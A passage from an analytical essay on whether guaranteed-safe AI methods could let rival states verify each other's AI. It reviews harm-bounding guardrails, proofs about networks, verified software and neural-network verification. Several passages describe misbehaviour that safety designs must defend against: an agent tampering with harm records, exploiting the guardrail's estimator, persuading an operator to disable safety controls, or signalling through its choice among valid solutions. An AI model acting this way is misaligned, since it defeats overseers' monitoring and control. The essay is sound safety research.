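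Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published the mathematics a year earlier in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority may outweigh the member who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with an absurd theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the data.

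The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent samples from an unchanging source. The predictor multiplies each theory's posterior (its probability given the data) by the probability of harm under that theory, and adopts the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the correct theory has the highest posterior. A different theory can then have the largest product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the adopted estimate is never below the true risk. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

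An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so in practice the observations are not independent, and the second theorem allows for this. The predictor ranks the theories by posterior and goes down the ranking, keeping a running total of the posteriors. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's own posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total. The bound is the highest probability of harm according to any theory on the list. If α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior (its probability before any data), then with probability at least 1−δ the bound is valid at all times.

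The proof resembles the argument behind the fault counter's alarm. The reciprocal of the correct theory's posterior does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior stays above δ times the prior, which is enough to keep the correct theory on the list.

Suppose inspectors consider 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 equally likely values for the fault counter's probability of a rise. After they record 100 changes, 22 of them rises, the posterior probabilities of these values are about 82%, 18% and 0.06%. For 99% confidence, they can set α to 0.003, which excludes 0.4. The bound is then the risk for a value of 0.3, about 0.0024, whereas a weighted average of the risks for all three values is about 0.0005.

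But the remaining 1% is again far larger than the limit of one in 10,000. For 99.99% confidence, α has to be about 0.00003, which puts the rate of 0.4 back on the list and raises the bound to 0.042.

If the inspectors collect more data and record 200 rises in 1,000 changes, only 0.2 remains on the list, even at 99.99% confidence, and the bound falls to 0.00006. Using a confidence interval, they got a bound of 0.00017 from the same data. The new bound is lower only because they ruled out every rate except 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before they started. If the true rate is 0.21, the real risk is about 0.00009 and the bound is too low. The theorem assumes that the correct theory has a prior above zero, which is a very demanding assumption for a model of the whole world.

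Records of harm can also cause problems because, as long as they are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. More accurate records cannot separate the two theories, and an agent might learn to avoid having harm recorded instead of avoiding the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest making α small enough to keep both theories under consideration. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory that predicts actual harm treats tampering as harmful.

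Researchers tested several guardrails in a simulated gambling game with ten possible actions. The agent learns which actions pay best, but the machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the agent's reward conflicts with safety. Results were averaged over 10,000 games of at most 25 turns each. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. At middling values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method, although a game with about a thousand possible theories is a very limited trial.

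A limit on the risk of each action also lets risk build up over many actions. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of games with 25 such actions will have at least one explosion, even if the guardrail estimates each risk exactly.

A Scientist AI's certificate would cover one proposed action in one context. To rely on it, State B would have to trust the developers' choice of theories and priors and their data about harm. It would also have to trust a neural network. Exact posteriors take too much computation for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect a trained network to estimate them. One of their open problems is how to correct for that network's errors, which the agent might learn to exploit. State B could check the theorem, but that would not show whether the network's estimate was right.

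### Proofs about a network's weights

A guardrail does not examine the agent's own network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove facts about a network from its weights, the numbers set during training. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

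The researchers could prove each network's accuracy by trying every possible input, because there were only 64^4, or about 16.8 million. This took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per network, and each additional number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64.

The researchers found a shorter proof by working out how the networks do the task. A network gives more attention weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into its output. The researchers proved that if a network of this type is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. They therefore had to check only the simple inputs. This proof took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than the longer proof, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

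Even shorter proofs, in which the researchers replaced parts of a network with simple approximations and assumed the worst about the differences, gave much weaker guarantees. One needed about 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70%, and others guaranteed less than 0.001%. The small errors in different parts of a network do little damage in practice, but nobody can explain briefly why they don't compound, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge. It would probably be much worse in a frontier model, where errors could build up over many more layers.

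Each proof combines a theorem that holds for every network of the same type with a calculation on one network's weights. State B's mathematicians could check the theorem once and repeat only the calculation for each new network. They would hardly have to trust anyone, but they would need State A's weights, which may be its most valuable secret.

State B could also use the method to examine State A's claims about how its network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade such explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof. A very weak bound would suggest that State A does not understand its network as well as it says.

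The certificate covers average performance over a defined set of inputs. A network with a 95.3% guarantee could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the certificate does not identify which ones. The method works for any formally defined score, so a future proof could bound harmful outputs instead of wrong answers, but the bound would need to be far tighter.

Researchers have since proved much stronger claims about small parts attached to language models. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examines small learned blocks that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people in families. It proves that none of the 23 blocks that learned the task ever wrongly answers yes. It also proves that these blocks correctly answer every question about two different people, however many statements there are, as long as the statements do not form a circle.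 Lean has checked the proof for nine of the blocks.

The checks also rejected five blocks that had failed to learn. One of these answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it could run until it settled. In use, however, the language model reads the answer after a fixed number of steps. At that point the block was still wrong on chains of four or more statements, which testing the settled answers could not have revealed.

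These proofs take the block's input as given. The language model's accuracy in translating text into that input still has to be measured, so an inspector would have an exact proof about one component and ordinary test results for the model around it.

### Proofs about single answers

Even a network that is far too complicated for a proof about its weights can prove that its answers are correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a network a self-proving model. The model gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, a short program that people have written and analysed. The verifier then accepts or rejects the answer.

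Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it is correct. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The verifier can easily confirm that 18 divides both numbers. To show that no larger number does, a model can supply the numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of this equation. It must therefore divide 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. The verifier needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and it doesn't matter how the model found the numbers.

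On any question, the verifier will accept a wrong answer with probability at most s, however powerful or deceptive the model is, and the verifier's designers can make s small. The model's own guarantee is only an average. If the verifier accepts its answers to 95% of questions from a given source, at least 95% minus s of its answers are correct. On the remaining questions, the user gets no certified answer and cannot tell whether the model was wrong or merely failed to prove a correct answer.

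Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. It can learn from records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or by trial and error, with a reward whenever the verifier accepts. They note that other researchers have widely adopted a version of the second method to train full-scale language models. But this training does not certify a model's later answers. For that, a verifier has to check each answer when the model gives it.

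State B could write the verifier itself and would need neither State A's weights nor any knowledge of its training, so this design requires less trust than any other. However, the guarantee applies only to questions that have a formal definition of a correct answer. The safety of a power grid plan has no such definition until both states accept a world model and a specification, so State B must still rely on the people who audited the world model and specification. Thousands of plans may also meet the specification, and an unsafe AI model could choose one that causes harm the specification doesn't cover.

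Developers could combine the designs. A frontier model might propose plans for the grid, each with a proof based on an audited world model, and certified chips would block any plan without a valid proof. State B would then have to trust both the auditors and the chip makers.

| Design | Object certified | Kind of guarantee | Main assumption | Present stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | One controller in one setting for a limited time | Upper limit on the probability of harm | The audited world model leaves out nothing important | Research plan; ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track |
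| Provably compliant systems | Programs and the hardware that runs them | Proof that formal rules hold in every case covered | The physical chips match their verified design | Proposal; some components exist, such as a verified operating-system kernel |
| Scientist AI | One proposed action in its context | Bound on the risk of harm, valid with a chosen probability | The correct theory is among those considered, and the estimated posteriors are accurate | Theorems and a simulated gambling game |
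| Compact proofs | One network with fixed weights | Minimum average score over a defined set of inputs | The inputs in use resemble those in the proof | Small transformers on a toy task |
| Self-proving models | One answer to one question | The verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer | People can define a correct answer formally | Theory and a transformer that does simple arithmetic |

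## What has been proved about real software and neural networks?

Most of these designs are still plans or toy demonstrations, but researchers have been proving facts about working programs for well over a decade and now do the same for neural networks. Their results give some idea of how much effort a proof takes and how well it holds up under attack.

### An operating system, a compiler and a helicopter

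seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps programs apart. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how an Australian team built it together with a proof of functional correctness. This means that its code, about 10,000 lines of C, does what its formal specification requires in every case. The proof rules out whole families of bugs that hackers rely on, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on access and can stop programs in separate compartments from influencing each other. A further proof shows that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code.

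Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. The team spent another nine person-years improving its tools. The kernel is slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 to pass a standard message between programs.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C programs into assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, proved that the translated program behaves as the original C code specifies. The code and proof together have 42,000 lines and took three person-years to write. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12% slower than those from a standard compiler at its second optimisation level.

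Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. A compiler translates in separate stages, which Leroy could verify one at a time. Its specification is also short, because the translated program only has to do what the original does, while a kernel's correct behaviour takes longer to describe.

CompCert is also a documented case of a verified system that went wrong. In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, which he had found with Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs. Some of the bugs were in CompCert's model of the hardware and in its front end, which reads the source program and which Leroy had not yet verified. Even after about six years of processor time, Regehr's team found none of the kinds of errors in CompCert's verified middle stages that it had found in the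 middle stages of every other compiler.

So the proof held for everything it covered, and the faults were in its assumptions. The error in the hardware model is like a wrong probability in the fault counter's world model, and ordinary testing was needed to find it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used both projects as evidence that its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the unprotected vehicles and their source code. The attackers took control of a quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

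Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, including about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new system was free of memory errors, would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and would eventually act on every valid message. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and failed to break in.

In the next phase, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. One compartment held the verified software and another held unverified software, including Linux and a camera program. This time DARPA gave the attackers full control of the Linux compartment from the start, but they could not get out of it on either vehicle. When they attacked the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera program, but everything the aircraft needed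 to fly kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

By the end of the programme, the helicopter also had a verified geofence, a monitor that stops it from leaving a permitted area. The geofence worked even when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera came with it already installed. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the US Congress then ordered the Defense Department to study the programme's methods.

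HACMS is strong evidence that proofs can stop skilled attackers, but the programme gave them no physical access to the vehicles in the first two phases. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct. Jamming can still prevent valid messages from reaching the quadcopter.

The most useful lesson for GS AI is probably that the researchers verified only a small part of the software and confined the rest, much as a gatekeeper is meant to confine an AI system. A neural network could run in the Linux compartment, and seL4 would then limit which files and devices it could reach. But the kernel cannot determine whether an action it permits is harmful. If a chatbot is allowed to send messages, a message that persuades someone to commit a crime breaks none of the kernel's rules.

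### How verifiers handle neural networks

To prove something about the outputs themselves, the verifier has to analyse the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard definition of the task, which is to show that no input in a given set produces an output in a given unsafe set. The problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network, at least in the worst cases.

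A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the leading tools work. The input, x, can be anything from −1 to 1. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with −x. The network adds the two results, and the verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier first calculates that each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to be at their maximum at once, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

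A network with n such neurons may need up to 2^n cases, too many to check even when n is a few hundred. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds that account for how the neurons depend on one another.

### What the verification competition found

Developers of these tools compete every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so AI can now help write the verifiers as well as the proofs.

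These are the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows a rule over a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
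| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to all pixels do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | The plan stays close to the grid's limits when demand varies | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state considered | 6 | 6 | 0 |
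| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The aircraft moves towards its target state | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have improved a lot. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the three best tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The large image classifier is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the classifier's tasks, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are harder because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways, which makes tight bounds difficult to calculate. The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer tasks and left out the images on which a simple method already worked, so the transformer results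 understate what verifiers can do.

A rival state would also want to know whether the verifiers are reliable. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, which its developer blamed partly on a late bug. A tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. Those results may be correct, but ACT had given ten wrong answers on other problems, and the organisers had little chance of catching a mistake because the α,β-CROWN team had left out most of the pictures with known counterexamples.

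To settle such a question, State B would need a proof certificate that its own checker could read. The competition does not yet require one, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring one a longer-term goal.

Many neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different computers may round differently. If a proof leaves very little margin, the network could still break the rule when it runs on a real computer. State B would therefore want a proof that allows for rounding on the hardware State A uses.

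### Certificates for learned controllers

Two of the problem sets come closer to what GS AI needs, because they describe how a system changes over time. In one, each task includes a neural certificate, a controller and equations for the machine it controls. The verifier must show that the certificate's conditions hold throughout a bounded range of states, not just near a few chosen examples. α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the twelve certificates and found errors in the other six, so training alone had produced several plausible but incorrect certificates.

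The other set concerns a quadrotor, a four-rotor aircraft that moves in only two dimensions in this example. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, a score that must fall at every step until the aircraft settles at its target. Its role in proving stability is roughly the same as V's role in bounding the fault counter's risk. The controller and the score are both neural networks, and the verifier checks ring-shaped regions of states where the score lies between two values.

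To simplify the problem, the researchers also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The 68 successful proofs therefore apply only to the imitation. To extend them to a real aircraft, someone would have to bound the imitation's errors and show that the equations describe the aircraft well enough.

The systems in these sets are also very small. The controllers in the first set track between two and six quantities, and the quadrotor has six, while a power grid has thousands. The proofs show that the method works on learned controllers, but they give little evidence about how well it would work on systems that could cause a catastrophe.

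### Why robustness is not safety

Most of the image tasks are about local robustness, which means that slight changes to a particular picture do not change the network's label for it. For the vision transformers, each of a picture's 3,072 colour values can move up or down by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. That allows up to about 10^1,466 altered copies, far more than anyone could test, but they make up only about one in 10^5,932 of the possible pictures of that size, and a person could hardly tell them apart. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same object from another angle.

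A useless network can also be robust. If it labels every picture "stop sign", even a picture of a child in the road, it will pass every robustness test on pictures of stop signs, however much anyone alters them.

Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove, but the guarantee is still limited. One network trained this way labelled 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify only 35% of the test pictures against changes of up to eight steps per colour value.

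Of these examples, the sentence classifiers are the closest to a chatbot. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers take several rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

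It found a wrong answer somewhere in 61% of the boxes. This may overstate the danger, because some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. But a new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also leaves out the language model that produces the numbers, which is by far the largest part of the system.

Proving something about a language model's answers to every possible prompt would be much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with structure the verifier can exploit, such as commands in a simple formal language. Users of a general-purpose assistant do not keep to such a language.

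Even a proof about every prompt would cover only the model's outputs, and whether a catastrophe happens also depends on what those outputs lead to in the world. The rules for the aircraft networks limit the advice they give, but none states that two aircraft will miss each other, because this also depends on how the pilots respond and how the aircraft fly. The tasks for the power-grid planner go further because they include equations for the flow of electricity and the limits on generators and lines. But their designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly follow physical laws. To prove "causes no catastrophe", a verifier would need a much broader model of the world and would have to trace the effects of many successive decisions.

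### Proofs written by AI

Proofs such as seL4's used to depend on a few specialists. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. AI systems can now do much of these specialists' work.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs and prove them correct. They call this task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an informal description without proving anything about it. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks.

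In one task, the model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits, and prove that the program meets its specification. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. The program can use any method that meets these conditions. If the checker rejects the program or its proof, the model is given the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

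The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean generally needs a more detailed proof. On a simpler task, proving that existing Dafny programs are correct, models' success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Results in Lean have since improved a great deal. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement by the company Harmonic that it had scored 96.8% on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in another Lean test, and 99 of them at a low effort setting. The software around a model made a large difference. With the same general method and effort setting, OpenAI's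 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 tasks in one coding tool and 100 in another.

Whole software projects are harder to verify than single tasks, because a change to one file can break a proof in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. One simple specification is that a new bank account must have a balance of zero. The best AI agent wrote all the code and proved every specification for 27 of the projects, but it proved no specifications for the hardest ones. Most of the failures involved properties that depend on many parts of a project, such as whether the messages in a protocol stay consistent. The agents tended to try proving each property separately instead of first proving the general results they needed.

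AI may also reduce the loss of speed that Fisher and colleagues observed in verified software. They argued that the loss arises because each optimization needs another proof, not because verified code is inherently slower. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can rewrite programs to run faster and prove the new versions equivalent to the originals.

Bursuc and Ye both found mistakes in the specifications themselves. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of specifications and found that a handful had trivial solutions, in some cases because a person had left out part of the intended meaning. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and this is very easy to prove.

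Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand and still missed several errors. They found these errors by letting the AI agents prove instead that no program could meet a specification or that the reference program was wrong. This is a promising use of AI provers, and both sides in a treaty could run such checks. The checks work less well for the faulty sorting rule, because programs can easily meet it. To recognise that fault, someone has to know that the output should contain the same items as the input.

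### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of checking

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking evidence so far that people can trust a proof they have not read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper to explain the argument. The code had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

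By the evening of the proof's release, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 of the proof's modules had compiled without errors. Lean's own checker had accepted every module, and two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes.

A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared five days after the release. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

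A comparison with seL4 gives a rough idea of how much AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs. The seL4 team wrote about 44,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 17 million lines would have taken almost 400 person-years, and the shorter version less than two. Length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and mathematicians had been looking for a proof of any length since 1859. For a treaty, the more important result is that checking still took little effort when the proof was extremely long and an AI had found much of it.

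However, the checkers could not confirm that the proof was about the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists this as the first of four conditions for accepting the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and number theorists had examined it carefully. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The remaining conditions were that the code compiled and that the checkers accepted the proof.

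This was relatively easy because mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis means. Rival states have no agreed world model or specification to start from, and there is a separate dispute over whether anyone can adequately describe the world and harm. A stronger prover makes a careless statement riskier because it is more likely to find a proof that exploits a gap in the statement, as with the sorting program that returns an empty list.

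### Results from ARIA's projects

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to produce such descriptions for real industries. One of its projects, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, the SAILS team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for Safeguarded AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems, but the reported results do not yet include a proof about a working supply chain. The amount of preparation suggests that describing an industry may take longer than proving something about it.

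As part of its move towards cybersecurity, ARIA has dropped the planned second phase of its application projects, though it is letting the first group finish. In 2026 it invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. According to ARIA's funding page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system. This setup closely resembles HACMS, and Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the 2017 account of that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA has not yet announced which teams it will fund, so there are no results to compare with those from the helicopter.

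## Can the world, and harm, be described well enough for a proof to matter?

ARIA's cybersecurity projects deal with programs, which follow rules that people wrote and can look up. Critics of GS AI doubt that anyone can describe a human body or a crowd, which have no such written rules, well enough for a proof to be worth having.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that something can get lost when developers turn the properties they care about into a specification, when they write a program to meet it, and when the program runs in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification, but argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the time would be better spent asking directly what could go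 wrong.

Andrew Dickson made a longer version of the argument in 2024, using the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

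### Missing rules and missing data

Dickson argues that biology and society have no complete set of rules to put into a model, and that nobody could collect the data on starting conditions that the model would need. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

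Omohundro replies that people do have the rules, because known physics accounts for everything that happens in ordinary conditions on Earth. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that a specification can forbid the AI system from creating conditions in which known physics might fail. They may well be right about physics, but this is little help to a safety engineer, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell from the equations for elementary particles. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on the state of human cells, which people have to infer from observations.

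Dickson's demand for complete data goes too far. Omohundro points out that people can prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. An engineer needs the weight's exact position and speed now to predict exactly where it will be in an hour, but an upper limit on its energy is enough to prove how far it can ever move. If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the weight has at most one joule of energy, it will never be more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, wherever it started. The fault counter's certificate works similarly.

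Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a brain. The amount of data a proof needs therefore depends on whether researchers can find a simple quantity that limits the danger. They have found many such quantities for machines but few for living things.

Dickson also expected AI to give little help with modelling until it was far more capable than human experts. AI has since become extremely good at finding proofs, an area where Dickson expected progress. AI can also read the scientific literature and draft equations, which should make modelling faster. But it still needs measurements of the cells or people being modelled, and many of them have never been measured.

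### Overestimates that are safe but useless

In 2025 Ammann replied to both critics that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. A model that allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps more, is a "sound overapproximation", so a proof about it also holds in reality.

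Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers could not easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still played well against people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's errors, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that this one was sound.

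Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is absurd to expect overestimates of complex systems that are both sound and informative. The fault counter shows how an overestimate can remain correct but become useless as the model allows a wider range of probabilities. If the model allows any probability of a rise up to 0.3, the highest possible risk is about 0.0024. If it allows any probability up to 0.5, the highest risk is 0.3. If it allows every probability, the highest risk is 1, which is a correct upper bound for any machine and therefore uninformative.

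The approach can therefore work only in fields where some range is both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Like Dalrymple, Ammann limits the claim to well-understood fields such as power grids, and excludes those dominated by chaotic effects. Ammann considers chatbots an unpromising use because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that GS AI is feasible, but to powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it matters. This is a fair criticism of some of the advocacy, and it matters a great deal for a treaty about general-purpose systems. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, because the same tools could produce them all, and that securing power grids and other infrastructure would leave a rogue AI with fewer ways to do harm. That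 is a good reason to fund the work, but State B would still have no proof about State A's most capable general model.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a weaker objection too, that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. But the guarantee is based on the assumption that the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks that assumption, though the word "guaranteed" makes it easy to forget.

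### A machine that makes DNA

Both sides have argued at length about machines that build DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists can't identify about 40% of the RNA in people. The gap in knowledge is real, though AI is speeding up science too much for the thousand years to be a useful forecast. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating a whole human body for years.

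Defenders of GS AI reply that they never proposed such a simulation. Omohundro wants a machine that builds only sequences digitally signed by an authorised body, such as a biosafety committee. The proof would show that the machine never builds an unsigned sequence, and the committee would still assess the biology. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

Ammann suggests a more ambitious test. A virus has to get into human cells to infect someone, so a screening program could model whether any protein that the sequence encodes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The program would have to model a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across rather than a whole body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells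 to work. Ammann accepts that the test is too hard for current science.

These proposals need very different amounts of biological knowledge:

| Rule for the machine | What the proof has to model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build only signed sequences | The machine and its lock | The committee signs something harmful |
| Never build a pathogen on a fixed list | The machine, and a definition of each pathogen and its variants | Someone designs a new pathogen |
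| Never build a virus that could enter human cells | How viral proteins interact with human ones | The sequence codes for a toxin, or for a virus that attacks crops |
| Never build anything harmful | Every way a sequence could affect people or their surroundings | The definition of "harmful" leaves something out |

The critics are right that nobody knows how to prove the last rule. The first two are much more realistic and would stop some attacks. But Omohundro's signed list works because people make the difficult judgement before the proof begins. Rival states would have to agree on who sits on the committee, and a research programme that depends on new sequences would have to wait for the committee's approval.

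### People who can be persuaded

Human psychology is an even harder case. Suppose an AI system plans the running of a power grid and an engineer approves each plan. Dalrymple and colleagues would prove the safety claim for a whole set of actions the engineer might take, rather than predict the engineer's behaviour. If that set includes every possible action, it includes switching off the safety controls at the AI's urging, and no planner could pass. Leaving that action out would assume away the danger. Finding a useful set in between would require knowing what each message could persuade each person to do. No science can currently establish this, so Hatfield-Dodds's pessimism about overestimates seems justified here.

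Ammann proposes keeping such an AI from talking to people at all. Operators would contain it and release only solutions that a verifier had checked. The AI could still send a hidden message through its choice of solution. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, its choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann therefore suggests also proving that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

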